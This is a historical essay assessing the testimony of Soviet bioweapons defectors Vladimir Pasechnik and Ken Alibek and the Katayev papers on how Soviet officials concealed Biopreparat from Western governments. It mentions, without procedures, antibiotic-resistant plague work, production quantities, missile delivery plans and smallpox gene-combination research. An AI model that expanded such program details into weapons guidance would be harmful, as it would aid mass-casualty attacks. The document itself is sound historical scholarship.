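Over the following months, Pasechnik described Biopreparat as a civilian front for a network of laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people and was funded by the military. He said it had cost more than 1.5 billion rubles over fifteen years, which is consistent with the budget of 100 million rubles a year that Urban reports. False financial plans made the institutes' weapons research look like ordinary biotechnology. He warned that the work might eventually move into small mobile laboratories that nobody could find. With his help, the British listed twenty excuses that Soviet officials might give for suspicious activities.

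Pasechnik said that in 1984 Biopreparat's council had ordered intensive work on plague, to begin the next year. The goal was a strain that antibiotics could not treat. His claims were more modest than journalists' later accounts of a "superplague". He said the project was unfinished when he left and that the improvements so far had come from conventional selection, not genetic engineering. An attempt to engineer the bacterium that causes tularemia, a debilitating and sometimes fatal disease, had failed in field tests.

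Reports conflict on how much plague Pasechnik said the Soviets could produce. According to Hoffman, he said the military could make two tons a year and was already loading it into warheads, which it had to refill every few months. The Irish Times obituary *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* and Tucker both give 200 kilograms a week, about five times as much, though the obituary adds that the Soviets apparently made only enough for testing. Pasechnik had not worked in production, so he probably got these figures from other people, and they deserve less trust than his account of his own institute.

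Pasechnik said his institute had been told to develop a way to release agents from a vehicle flying about 200 feet above the ground. He had not worked on the vehicle, but his debriefers concluded that it must be a cruise missile. Alibek and Handelman confirm that this was the purpose, though Alibek did not know what came of the research. Pasechnik's testimony was therefore good evidence of a project but not of a finished weapon. He doubted that plague shells would be of much use in battle, but he thought a plague attack on a city of 100,000 people would kill about half of them. He also said that Biopreparat's council had discussed giving agents to special forces or terrorists, whose attacks Moscow could deny.

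The debriefers repeatedly asked Pasechnik whether Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the program. Pasechnik was certain that Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, had attended high-level meetings on it in 1988, and he inferred from how the Soviet system usually worked that Gorbachev must know anything Shevardnadze knew. Alibek later wrote that Shevardnadze had not been briefed, but a Central Committee official's notes show Shevardnadze discussing the cover stories at a meeting in 1989.

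### How the British tested him

MI6 code-named the case Truncate. Davis and an MI6 officer did most of the questioning, and David Kelly, the head of microbiology at Porton Down, occasionally joined them. The Irish Times reports that officials were cautious at first because people in the West knew little about Pasechnik. A defector might exaggerate to make himself valuable, or Moscow might have sent him to mislead the British.

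Specialists could judge whether Pasechnik's science made sense and see how he handled questions beyond his knowledge. Davis recalled that Pasechnik distinguished between what he knew personally, what he had learned from data, what someone had told him and what he had picked up in conversation. "He never, ever stretched things," Davis said. Pasechnik also volunteered that several projects had failed, which he would have had little reason to do if he were trying to inflate the threat. This made him more credible, although what he had heard from others could still have been false.

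The debriefers could also compare his account with the intelligence Britain and the United States had already collected, which Kelly (2002), in *The Trilateral Agreement*, calls "impressive". The Americans made their own checks. Joshua Lederberg, a microbiologist and Nobel laureate, traveled to Britain to interview Pasechnik. He returned shocked by what he had heard about smallpox and convinced that the defector was genuine. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control director, asked the agency's technical teams to look for the sites in satellite data and check other details.

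Satellites could locate the buildings, but inspectors had to visit them to check what went on inside. Kelly writes that the Americans and British chose the four institutes they visited in January 1991 because Pasechnik knew them well and had given recent, detailed information about them. A member of the visiting team told PBS that this information was enough to make the team prepare for the worst case.

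By then Soviet officials had had more than a year to clean out the places Pasechnik had told the West about. A few weeks after he defected, a group of Biopreparat managers and KGB officers decided to destroy everything at his institute related to secret military work. They knew what he had seen there, so they knew what inspectors would look for.

### The doubters

The main obstacle in London and Washington was an older belief that a nuclear power had no use for germ weapons. Britain had abandoned its own in the 1950s, once it had a nuclear deterrent. Jones, who ran the defense intelligence unit for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, recalled the usual reasoning: "why on earth would they need biological weapons?" Only two people in his unit specialized in chemical and biological warfare. Davis told Frontline that the American biological weapons program had been highly successful, but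 many people believed the United States had given it up because the weapons did not work.

MacEachin had been one of the doubters. He thought Washington's few biological weapons specialists had gone beyond the evidence too many times. He also had what he considered authoritative information that professional Soviet officers saw germs as devices for terrorists, with no value on the battlefield. He thought filling a long-range missile with them would waste the missile. His information about the officers may well have been correct, but the 15th Directorate ran the program in secret, so the opinions of ordinary commanders revealed little about its plans. Their low opinion of germs on the battlefield also did not rule out using them against cities, which Pasechnik's evidence pointed to.

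In February 1990 MacEachin told a small White House group on arms control that Pasechnik was credible, though he still wanted corroboration. By then, officials in London were debating how much Gorbachev knew. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher had been the first Western leader to say she could do business with him, and Pasechnik's evidence suggested that Gorbachev might be deceiving her.

### Why one witness moved two governments

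Kelly, who had helped question Pasechnik, believed that senior policy makers took notice only because of the defection. Unlike the earlier sources, Pasechnik could testify to the work's purpose, because he had spent years carrying out the program's orders.

Pasechnik also supplied names, places and projects that Western leaders could raise with their Soviet counterparts. Governments often hesitate to use secret intelligence this way because it may expose an agent or a method of collection. The risk here was small because Moscow already knew that he had left and could guess what he was saying.

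Pasechnik also described a greater danger than analysts had imagined. Ministers could leave a possible new battlefield toxin to specialists, but they had to deal with a plague weapon aimed at cities themselves. A summary went to the Joint Intelligence Committee, whose reports go to the monarch and the prime minister.

The matter was politically urgent in Washington because the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating cuts in nuclear weapons and in the armies facing each other in Europe. MacEachin warned the White House group that if even part of Pasechnik's story held up and the problem remained unsolved, "we ain't going to get a single arms control agreement." He imagined Jesse Helms, a conservative senator who already accused Moscow of breaking other treaties, using the evidence to block every new one. President George H. W. Bush therefore had to deal with the issue before every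 detail was confirmed.

Pasechnik's testimony might have achieved much less without earlier intelligence. Davis and his colleagues could see how his account connected the fragments they already had, and without those fragments it would have been much easier to dismiss.

### Keeping the secret

Bush decided not to make the evidence public. When he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, they talked for eight hours and never mentioned biological weapons. Secretary of State James Baker did not raise them with Gorbachev in February 1990 either. That spring the CIA briefed a few members of Congress and swore them to secrecy. After the US and Britain protested to Moscow in May, Bush and Thatcher each spoke to Gorbachev in private.

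American officials kept Pasechnik's account quiet mainly because they needed Gorbachev. Communist governments in Eastern Europe were collapsing, and Washington wanted Soviet consent to a united Germany inside NATO. Dennis Ross, one of Secretary of State James Baker's closest aides, later said he and his colleagues had wondered how much more pressure Gorbachev and Shevardnadze could bear, and that "Germany is bigger than anything else." A public scandal might have weakened both men and angered Congress. American officials also hoped that private pressure would be enough to end the program. One told Newsweek that they did not want to embarrass Gorbachev but had warned him they would go public if necessary.

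The threat to go public was weak, because doing so would have hurt Gorbachev, whom the West was trying to protect. His government denied the charge, and Washington and London still kept quiet. Alibek was told at Biopreparat that they had promised silence in return for a full answer, and he writes that the answer they received was false.

Alibek considered the silence a mistake. In *Biohazard* he says it gave the program "unexpected breathing space" and that research on new weapons continued for two more years. He thought disclosure might have forced Gorbachev to end the program at once. That is possible, but his own account gives reasons for doubt. He says the KGB's chairman recommended closing the production lines because the West now knew about them. Alibek then shut some down while other managers built new facilities for weapons work. Officials who evaded their government's orders then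 might also have done so after a public scandal.

Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik's account secret, so when the BWC's members agreed in 1991 to exchange declarations about past offensive programs, they had no public record of what he had revealed. Independent scientists who doubted the American charges could not examine the best evidence for them. The secrecy also left a small number of officials to judge his reliability, most of whom worked for the governments making the accusation.

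The British press first named Pasechnik in January 1993, more than three years after he defected and nine months after Yeltsin had banned the program. Urban's interview in the Spectator of January 23 gives his full name and states that the British press had never mentioned it before. Pasechnik also spoke to the BBC program Newsnight that month, and Newsweek named him in its issue of February 1. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, incorrectly dates the first naming to 1994, citing a Sunday Times article of March 27 that year.

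## The testimony of Ken Alibek and other insiders

Ken Alibek, known in the Soviet Union as Kanatjan Alibekov, was Biopreparat's first deputy chief until early 1992 and reached the United States that October. He outranked Vladimir Pasechnik and had directed weapons production and testing, which Pasechnik knew about mostly secondhand. Alibek later became the program's best-known public witness, but he mixed what he had seen with rumor, inference and advice on American policy, so his claims have to be sorted by how he came to know them.

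### The view from headquarters

Alibek was a Kazakh who trained as a military physician and spent thirteen years at remote laboratories and plants. CISSM (2013) describes him as a former head of one of the largest Soviet production facilities. In *Ken Alibek*, Hollon recounts that in 1983 Alibek went alone into a room at the tularemia plant he directed to investigate a suspected leak. He moved to Biopreparat's Moscow headquarters in 1987 and became first deputy chief the next year, at 38. He was an army colonel but also carried papers that identified him as a civilian employee.

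Pasechnik had run one institute, while Alibek approved budgets and promotions across the whole organization and attended weekly meetings at army headquarters, the Kremlin, the Central Committee or one of the institutes. He worked from a five-year plan that listed nearly 300 projects, and twice a month he received intelligence reports on foreign biological weapons programs.

Alibek knew less about what happened after Biopreparat handed its work to the Defense Ministry, which Biopreparat's managers called "the Customer". He did not meet officers from the unit that armed bombers and missiles with the weapons he had helped to develop until 1988. In an appendix to *Biohazard*, Alibek and Handelman say that their list of the facilities run by Biopreparat, the Health Ministry and the Academy of Sciences is complete. Alibek adds that he knew of a few military and agricultural sites only indirectly,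 and that nobody told him about the KGB's.

### Why he left

In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that toured four American sites, among them the former weapons centers at Fort Detrick in Maryland, Dugway in Utah and Pine Bluff in Arkansas. In *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, a 1998 Frontline interview, he said he had set out convinced that the Americans still had a secret program. At Dugway he saw rusty door fittings and flaking paint. At Pine Bluff he picked up a notebook from a dusty floor, with entries from 1973. In a converted weapons building nearby, scientists were grafting bird skin onto mice to study transplant rejection. One Soviet colonel stopped the bus to climb a water tower that had looked suspicious to him.

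Alibek concluded that the American program was over, partly from what he saw and partly because Soviet intelligence could name no other suspicious sites. Others in the delegation disagreed. Kelly records that the visitors also saw a usable weapons test range at Dugway and derelict filling lines at Pine Bluff, and that the Soviet side claimed the United States had kept a mothballed capability. That claim supports Alibek's account of what happened in Moscow afterwards. He says he reported that there was no American program, but that Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, helped write a summary for the Kremlin that claimed the opposite. He also told Frontline that the general in charge of the 15th Directorate had threatened to fire subordinates on the tour who found no evidence.

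By Alibek's account, Kalinin's summary finally convinced him to leave. But the tour cannot have been his only reason, because Kalinin had been holding Alibek's army resignation letter since the failed coup of August 1991, four months before the trip. The two men had quarreled for two years. The Soviet Union also dissolved within days of Alibek's return, which left him feeling like a foreigner in Moscow. He left the army on January 13, 1992, and Biopreparat in February.

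Alibek went to work for a Kazakh bank. His telephones began to crackle, and policemen stood outside his building noting when he came and went. In June, officials at Kazakhstan's Defense Ministry offered to make him a major general if he would run a new "medical-biological directorate" that included the old weapons plant at Stepnogorsk. He took this as an invitation to resume weapons work and refused. Soon afterwards, a friend in the KGB let slip that he would never get permission to leave Russia with his family.

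Alibek still had the business card of Lisa Bronson, a Pentagon official who had escorted the American tour. She had repeatedly challenged the delegation about the Soviet program, and he and his colleagues had denied that it existed. He asked a Russian businesswoman in New York to call her, and by July he had heard that he would be welcome. When he visited New York in September, the Americans urged him to stay, but he went back for his wife and three children. The family left Russia the next month after a supposed holiday in Almaty. Alibek has never revealed the rest of the route, because officials in several countries helped him.

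### The unnamed source of August 1992

London and Washington had another new source before Alibek arrived. Kelly writes that on August 22, 1992, British Foreign Secretary Douglas Hurd and Lawrence Eagleburger of the US State Department protested to Moscow after receiving "further defector information" about continuing violations and the involvement of Pasechnik's old institute. Urban, who obtained a copy of their letter, dates it August 24. Hurd and Eagleburger wrote that parts of the program were continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge, including work toward industrial production of a plague strain resistant to 16 antibiotics.

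At least some of this information described work that continued after Yeltsin banned the program on April 11, so it must date from between then and late August. Pasechnik had been in Britain since 1989 and could not have observed that work. Alibek is also an unlikely source. He had left Biopreparat in February, and although the Americans knew by July that he wanted to come, his debriefing began only after he arrived in October, and he describes no earlier exchange of information.

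Neither Kelly nor Urban names the source. Leitenberg refers to "additional defections" before September 1992, which suggests more than one person, and Urban thought MI6 and the CIA might have recruited people who were still working in Biopreparat. The details about the Leningrad institute suggest that the source had worked there or dealt with it closely. The British and Americans had evidence of continuing violations when they negotiated the Trilateral Agreement in September, and they did not get it from debriefing Alibek.

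### A year of questions

For most of his first year in the United States, Alibek drove nearly every weekday morning to an office in Virginia, where officials from the intelligence agencies and the Departments of State, Defense and Agriculture questioned him. They asked which laboratories and production lines had closed and how much of the stockpile was gone. He was disappointed that they showed little interest in what the weapons could do or in his views on strategy. One analyst told him they were "only interested in what you know", not in what he thought could happen.

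Alibek thought this attitude showed a deep misunderstanding of biological weapons, but questioning him this way was sensible. He was an authority on Biopreparat's laboratories but had no special knowledge of Russia's future intentions, and a witness who speculates at length can easily confuse what he knows with what he is guessing.

Two months into the sessions, Alibek met William Patrick, who had led weapons development at Fort Detrick until 1969 and could compare Alibek's technical answers with his own experience. By Alibek's account, Patrick buried his head in his hands when he heard how the Soviet weapons were made. Patrick's background made him a well-qualified check on Alibek at first, but he later became a colleague too, when the two wrote a secret history of both countries' programs together.

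The formal sessions ended in late 1993. The American government did not announce the defection because, Alibek says, Moscow had demanded secrecy. News reports in 1993 and 1994 mentioned a second defector without naming him. Outsiders have had to judge Alibek mainly by his public statements, which began in 1998, six years after he left Biopreparat.

### Going public

India Environment Portal's *Defector details Soviet Germ project* (1998), a February 25 news item, reported Ken Alibek's claim that Soviet plans for a third world war included preparing "hundreds of tons" of anthrax. On May 20, at a hearing on terrorism before the Joint Economic Committee of Congress, he proposed research into drugs that would strengthen the body's general defenses against infection. In the Frontline interview, he also moved from the Soviet past to the danger of terrorism and then to his proposal for medical research.

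Alibek's *Biohazard* came out in 1999. The publisher billed him on the cover as "the man who ran it", although he had been Kalinin's deputy. The book presents long conversations from years earlier as direct speech, and Alibek is the only source for most of them, so these scenes are best read as reconstructions. The book is more useful than the interviews in one respect, because Alibek often explains how he learned something.

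### What he saw, what he heard and what he inferred

Alibek's strongest evidence concerns work he did or managed himself. He supervised weapons tests on animals on an island in the Aral Sea, and he developed a more potent form of anthrax. In 1989 he approved 100,000 rubles for a project at Vector to combine the smallpox virus with genes from another virus, and he promoted the scientist in charge. He also lobbied the Health Ministry to move the country's official smallpox samples from Moscow to Vector, so that permitted research would provide cover for the secret research already under way there. The ministry turned him down at the time. He also described helping to deceive foreign inspectors in 1991. These are all admissions of his own part in an illegal program, and he had little reason to invent them.

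His stockpile figures have a weaker basis. He told Frontline that Kirov had stored about 20 tons of plague and Zagorsk about 20 tons of smallpox, and that Sverdlovsk had made hundreds of tons of anthrax. All three sites belonged to the Defense Ministry, and he did not explain where the numbers came from. When the interviewer asked for a total, he said nobody had calculated it that way. He put the amount in storage at "dozens or even hundreds of tons" and added that some weapons had only been prepared for stockpiling, so his larger figures should not be read as a count of loaded bombs.

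Some of Alibek's most dramatic claims came from colleagues. A few months before Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989, a senior officer of the 15th Directorate told him that aircraft had attacked the guerrillas there at least once between 1982 and 1984 with glanders, a disease of horses that can also infect people. When Alibek repeated the story at a debriefing, an American intelligence official was startled and said there had been periodic reports of unexplained disease among the guerrillas.

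He grew more confident in 1998, when a Russian magazine reported that the Sverdlovsk site had made bacteria for use against machinery in Afghanistan. The report supported his view only if, as he supposed, the magazine's source had confused two related bacteria. The appendix to *Biohazard* also lists a Soviet air base, "exact location unknown", that may have been used for such attacks. This evidence adds little to one officer's boast, and disease is common among guerrillas living in mountains without doctors.

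The case against Cuba was also secondhand. Alibek reported that Kalinin had visited the island in 1990 and come home convinced that it had a weapons program. A former colleague told Alibek that five Biopreparat scientists were working in Iran. Kalinin and the colleague may have been right, but Alibek could not confirm either claim.

Alibek attended the 1988 meeting at which officers discussed arming long-range missiles with biological agents, though he learned from a general that the leadership had already decided to do it. The officers did not tell him which cities they would attack. He told Frontline in 1998 that "we can assume" New York, Los Angeles and Chicago were targets. In his 1999 book, he wrote that these cities and Seattle had come up as targets at later meetings. He may have remembered more when he wrote the book. But he presented the list as a guess in the interview, and historians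 should prefer that more cautious version unless another witness supports the account in the book.

Alibek based several other claims on thin evidence. On a visit to India in 1989, he noticed coded locks and soldiers inside a government biotechnology building, and a guard followed him to the bathroom. He and his colleagues took this as a sign of weapons work. He also suspected that Moscow had had a spy in the American program before 1969, because the two countries had often tested the same things within about a year of each other. A spy is possible, since a former Soviet intelligence general had written that secret American material reached Moscow in the 1940s and 1950s. Leitenberg points to simpler, public sources for at least some of the borrowing. A leading scientist in the wartime American program published two books that the Soviets used, and the Pentagon later released technical details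 of its weapons.

According to The Times, Alibek told people that Pasechnik's revelations had led Gorbachev to end the program. Alibek was well placed to see Biopreparat's reaction but not to know Gorbachev's reasons. He also told Frontline that managers had begun to feel pressure in 1986 or 1987, at least two years before Pasechnik left, when the government asked whether they could open some sites to foreigners without revealing what the sites were for.

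### Was Russia still at work?

Above all, Alibek inferred that Russia had never fully given up offensive research. In early 1994 he read an article by the scientist he had promoted at Vector. It described adding foreign genes to vaccinia, a much milder relative of smallpox, and he recognized this as a step in the project he had funded in 1989. More such articles followed. In 1997 scientists at Obolensk reported making a strain of anthrax that could overcome vaccines. Alibek wrote that there was "no doubt in my mind" that Vector was following the original plan.

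Alibek's debriefers answered that he could not deduce intentions from the kind of research being done, and that they would treat the work as peaceful until they had a compelling reason not to. Some scientists doubted that smallpox and Ebola could be combined into one weapon, and others asked why anyone would want to do so when each was deadly enough alone. Peter Jahrling, an Army virologist who had attended some of the early debriefings, called the idea "sheer fantasy". Alibek replied that weapons designers had never stopped improving a weapon just because it was already good enough. He conceded that he had no way of knowing whether anyone had made the combined virus.

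Unlike his critics, Alibek knew the secret purpose of the original experiments, which was a good reason to watch Vector closely. But he had lost track of the project by 1990, and the same scientists could have continued a familiar line of research for publications, grants or vaccines after the military stopped paying. Alibek made the critics' point himself in the Frontline interview, when he said of this kind of experiment that "we cannot say what could be the real purpose".

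He reasoned the same way about the closed military laboratories, noting that Russia had promoted their commanders to general, that Kalinin still held a military rank, and that the United States regularly allowed visits to its own comparable laboratory. He told Frontline that Russia kept the sites closed because it was doing weapons work there, but what he knew established only his next point, that nobody could tell what the sites were capable of without seeing them.

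Officials also argued that Moscow would not risk its partnership with Washington or waste scarce money on biological weapons. Alibek replied that a weakened army facing separatist wars might find them more useful than before. But he also believed that the stockpiles were gone and that offensive research had ended at the institutes of the Academy of Sciences and of the Health and Agriculture Ministries. He probably would have left this out if he had only wanted to frighten his audience.

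### The pressures on a public witness

Alibek had a financial interest in the subject from the start. Before he left Russia, his American contacts promised to arrange paid consulting work for him in biological defense. In 1995 a man who said he represented the South Korean government offered him a large sum for what he knew, and a French diplomat and a friend with Israeli connections later approached him too. Alibek says he put them all off, partly because he feared helping someone build weapons, though he admitted that the rewards would have been high.

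By 1998 Alibek worked for an American research company, and he later became president of Advanced Biosystems, a biodefense firm. In that role, he warned in *Biological Weapons in the 21st Century* that these weapons had become a real threat "as never before". He told Frontline that research into boosting the immune system could make biological weapons "absolutely useless" within three to five years if the government funded it. His expertise in making the weapons did not qualify him to promise this, and a firm like his could benefit if officials believed him.

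His readers in Washington also wanted to hear about the threat. In May 1998, President Bill Clinton proposed $420 million for a reserve of vaccines and antibiotics, and in January 1999 he announced $1.4 billion for defense against biological and chemical terrorism. Few people could describe the danger from experience, which made Alibek valuable to anyone arguing for such spending. But he disagreed with parts of the government's plans, arguing that stockpiling vaccines would do little for civilians and that detectors in public buildings were a poor investment.

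To support his approach, he cited a scientific committee that in December 1998 gave high priority to research on drugs effective against many bacteria and viruses. He treated this as an endorsement of general immune protection, but a drug that kills many kinds of germs is different from one that stimulates the immune system.

But Alibek also faced pressure to say less. American officials cautioned him against criticizing Russia too bluntly, and one told him that diplomacy required silence even if he was right. In 1998 a former colleague brought word from Moscow that Kalinin considered him a traitor and might have him killed if he returned. Oleg Ignatiev, who had overseen biological weapons at the Military-Industrial Commission, told an American guest that he had named two pet monkeys Pasechnik and Alibekov and beat one or the other when he was in a bad mood. Alibek answered the charge of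 treason by saying that he had betrayed his oath as a doctor when he made weapons, and that Russia had betrayed its own people.

These interests do not show that any particular claim is false. They give the most reason to doubt his forecasts and his warnings about terrorists, which concerned matters outside his experience and became more frequent after he began to earn his living from biodefense. There is much less reason to doubt his account of Biopreparat's structure, because he had described it to the government years before he had a book to sell.

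### Popov, Domaradskij and the others

Pasechnik and Alibek gave their first accounts separately, to different governments and three years apart. Alibek had also seen Biopreparat's managers scramble after Pasechnik disappeared, which is hard to reconcile with the early suspicion that Moscow had sent Pasechnik to mislead the British. However, the two men had worked in the same organization, under the same generals. Each could confirm from experience what Biopreparat ordered its institutes to do, but when they agree about military stocks or war plans, they may both be repeating what the same officers told them.

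Sergei Popov was a biochemist who led a division at Vector and then at Obolensk, according to an introduction to his November 2000 interview that the blog jbmoore61 (2008) reposted. He worked at Vector from 1976 to 1986 and at Obolensk until 1992, when he defected to Britain. He could therefore testify firsthand, without relying on Alibek, about research that Alibek knew as an administrator. His public statements are less independent. Alibek told NOVA, the American science program, that Popov was "my friend and my coworker now", and said the two had discussed conditions in Russia the night before. If both men warned about Russia after that, their warnings would not count as coming from two separate witnesses.

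Igor Domaradskij, another senior Biopreparat scientist, never defected. He published a memoir in Russia in 1995, three years before Alibek spoke in public, so he could not have borrowed from Alibek's interviews or book. An English edition followed in 2003. Russian law forbids disclosing details of secret programs from before 1992, which gave him reason to withhold information but little reason to exaggerate. His memoir is the most independent of the public accounts by senior insiders, though he wrote it after Yeltsin had admitted the program and the press had reported Pasechnik's story.

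Other insiders spoke anonymously. In December 1992 Urban visited Pasechnik's old institute, where the new director, Yevgeny Sventitsky, told him that it had never been directly involved in making biological weapons. Pasechnik said that Sventitsky had run the chamber for testing bacteria bombs. During the visit, another scientist whispered to Urban not to believe the director, who "would put black death on the Nevsky Prospekt", the city's main street, if Moscow told him to. The scientist offered no facts that anyone could check, but he still worked at the institute and had no foreign government to please.

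## What Soviet and Russian officials said in public and wrote in private

Soviet officials denied having biological weapons from the time they ratified the BWC, and in 1975 Moscow declared that it had none. When American diplomats later asked about Sverdlovsk, the Foreign Ministry accused them of harming the treaty or destroying détente. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union's yearly declarations to other treaty members described a purely defensive program, according to Leitenberg's slides for CISSM. The papers of Vitaly Katayev, a member of the Central Committee's staff, preserve what some of the same officials wrote to each other.

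### Katayev's papers

Katayev designed aircraft and rockets before he joined the Central Committee's defense industry department in 1974. The Online Archive of California's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* lists diaries of his notes from meetings of weapons designers and party leaders. He also kept copies of internal memos. The collection, now at the Hoover Institution at Stanford, runs to more than 10,000 pages. David Hoffman used it for his history of the arms race and published eight of the papers on biological weapons, translated and summarized, in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010).

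Officials wrote these papers for colleagues, most of whom knew the secret, so they had less reason to pretend than when they addressed foreigners. But the collection holds only papers that reached one official, Katayev, who also helped manage the concealment. Nothing in it explains the original decision of 1971.

By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing biological weapons, which it called "Special Problems" in its papers. It expected a treaty banning chemical weapons, then under negotiation, to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. Leitenberg's slides describe an 18-month timetable for destroying the stockpiles and the lines that filled the weapons. The Defense Ministry and Biopreparat then won repeated extensions, into 1990. The leadership did not order an end to advanced research, and officials expected production to continue until mid-1991.

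Some officials were still arguing for the weapons' value in 1989. On July 27, Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, told a Politburo commission that biological weapons were a poor man's atom bomb. Katayev wrote down the price comparison, which Hoffman reproduces: $2,000 for conventional weapons, $800 for nuclear, $60 for chemical and $1 for biological. Kalinin would have had no reason to make this comparison if Biopreparat were just a vaccine enterprise. Three months later Vladimir Pasechnik defected, and the officials in charge had to decide how much to admit.

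### The argument over Sverdlovsk

They began with the 1979 outbreak. The U.S. State Department was still pursuing the matter in May 1989, when it was preparing questions about the military site. Moscow had by then corrected its earlier information about the site's location.

The first of the eight papers is a draft reference note on the causes of the outbreak, dated December 19, 1989. It says that people at home and abroad kept asking about Sverdlovsk, and that senior officials had discussed the matter and decided to keep blaming natural causes. It also hints that the military compound might have been involved. The note is good evidence that officials chose their explanation for its political effect, but weaker evidence of what happened in 1979, because the staff member who wrote it ten years later could have been relying on the same rumors that had reached the CIA.

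On January 5, 1990, the Foreign Ministry proposed slightly more openness. It sent 15 people a draft Central Committee resolution under which Moscow would tell the West that it was investigating the accident and offer to exchange some information with the United States.

Dmitri Yazov, the defense minister, objected five days later in the second paper. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound, and he opposed any exchange with the Americans because it would contradict Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. An honest exchange could contradict those claims only if they were false, so his objection implied that the Soviet Union had had such weapons.

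The Foreign Ministry gave in the next day. In the third paper, Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording", and the passage was removed from the resolution. In the fourth, Katayev and another Central Committee official complained that Karpov should not have circulated the draft and had "no right to disclose" such information. They were worried about a leak inside the government, since all 15 people on the list were Soviet officials.

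The quarrel shows that the Foreign Ministry had at least some idea of what it was helping to hide, and that it had little influence. Its diplomats had to answer the foreign protests, but one letter from the Defense Ministry made them withdraw even an offer to say that an investigation was under way.

### The protest of May 1990

The American and British ambassadors in Moscow, Jack Matlock and Sir Rodric Braithwaite, delivered their governments' joint démarche on May 14, 1990. Leitenberg dates it to mid-March in his 2014 paper, but he almost certainly meant mid-May. In the same paper, he writes that Western leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow on as many as fifteen occasions, beginning in May 1990. His slides also date the démarche to May, and the Soviet reaction in Katayev's papers begins on May 15.

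Ambassadors Matlock and Braithwaite told Alexander Bessmertnykh, the first deputy foreign minister, that they had information that the Soviet Union was running a large, secret biological weapons program, and they promised discretion. Bessmertnykh's detailed notes are the fifth paper. Leitenberg's slides name another recipient of the protest, Berdennikov. This is compatible with Hoffman's account because the ambassadors protested to more than one official.

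Bessmertnykh's notes prove that the Foreign Ministry's leadership knew of the accusation from that day on, but not that the accusation was true, since he was only writing down what two foreigners told him.

### Zaikov's letter to Gorbachev

The sixth and most important paper is a typed letter of about three pages on the program's history and activities. Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent it to Gorbachev and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze on May 15, at Gorbachev's request. Zaikov wrote that by 1985, when the treaty had been in force for ten years, the Defense Ministry had "12 recipes and means for using them". A recipe here is a finished formulation of an agent.

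Yet the letter was also misleading. Hoffman calls it a very selective account and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to foreigners. Leitenberg also finds disinformation in it, and says Zaikov told Gorbachev the Americans were doing the same thing. Zaikov may have believed this, because the KGB had been telling Soviet weapons scientists so for years. If so, he was repeating someone else's falsehood, and Gorbachev could not easily check it.

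On the same day, Zaikov also signed a note to the Central Committee on what to discuss with US Secretary of State James Baker, who was about to arrive for talks. The six officials who sent it included Shevardnadze, Yazov and the KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov. The note, in the National Security Archive's *Excerpt from Minutes No 187 of CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1990), mentions nuclear testing, chemical weapons and missile technology but not biological weapons. The officials may have drafted it before the ambassadors called. It would also have been normal to keep such a subject out of a paper for the whole Politburo, and Zaikov wrote about it separately to two people.

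### Zagorsk, Camp David and the Kremlin

Two days later Shevardnadze took Baker sightseeing at the monastery at Zagorsk. On the way, in Shevardnadze's limousine with only two interpreters present, Baker raised the subject and handed over a short paper on what the United States knew. Baker remembered Shevardnadze replying that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out." Shevardnadze may not have known every detail in the paper, but he knew enough to make this answer false. He was an addressee of Zaikov's letter, and Katayev's notes from 1989 record him discussing the cover stories.

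President George H. W. Bush spoke to Gorbachev about the program in private at Camp David on June 2. Leitenberg harshly criticizes Bush's performance in these conversations, saying that Bush kept telling Gorbachev he wasn't sure and found a ten-page CIA summary too much to read and deliver himself. Leitenberg adds that this account depends on Soviet records and Gorbachev's own book, and that Soviet officials and Gorbachev had an interest in making the American charge look hesitant.

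Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher was more direct when she met Gorbachev in the Kremlin on June 8. She told him that Britain had information about biological weapons work in his country and that this caused "grave concern". According to Hoffman, Gorbachev answered, "Apparently, we have facilities working in this field, but not quite in this direction."

The official British record of the meeting stayed secret until December 2016. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union*, a catalogue entry for that record, confirms that biological weapons were among the topics. *Prime Minister's Meeting with President Gorbachev in the Kremlin* (Powell, 1990), a letter Thatcher's private secretary wrote on the day of the meeting, describes Gorbachev as good-humored throughout and accompanied only by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev. Much of the talk was about Germany, and Gorbachev said that a united Germany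 should confirm that it renounced nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

According to Leitenberg, Gorbachev's answers changed over the following months. At first he said that he didn't know but would find out. Later he said the Soviet Union had no such weapons, and added that he had heard the Americans did, which is what Zaikov had told him. On March 15, 1991, when Baker spoke of a colossal Soviet program, Gorbachev asked whether it might all be "fantasy". Baker said he didn't think so. Gorbachev's answer to Thatcher was evasive and conceded that the facilities existed, so the statement in Urban's article in The Spectator (1993) that he "flatly denied" the charge at summit meetings is true only of his later answers.

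### "We have no biological weapons"

The Foreign Ministry also had to give the ambassadors a written reply. The Military-Industrial Commission and Biopreparat wrote it, and Alibek took it to Karpov. Leitenberg's slides quote Karpov as telling Alibek, "I know that none of what is written here is true." The story probably comes from Alibek, who recounted many such scenes from memory, but Karpov's defeat in January makes it believable.

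Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in Paris in July, and the two were due to meet again near Lake Baikal on August 1. Officials met in Zaikov's office on July 27 and July 30 to prepare an answer. The last two of the eight papers are their draft, which the Meselson Archive printed as *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), and the talking points Shevardnadze used.

Both contain the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Both also state that "at present", or "at the present time", the Soviet Union was doing nothing that would breach the treaty. This wording did not cover past activity. It may also have let some of the drafters feel that they were not quite lying about the stockpile, which Leitenberg says was destroyed between 1989 and 1991. But weapons research was continuing, so the statement about current activity was false even if the stockpile was already gone.

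In the draft, Shevardnadze was to say only that the political leadership had looked into the question of compliance. The final version added a sentence saying that the leadership had taken "special decisions" and told the authorities to ensure rigorous compliance. An attentive listener could have wondered whether the country had always obeyed the treaty, since it would not have needed special decisions if it had.

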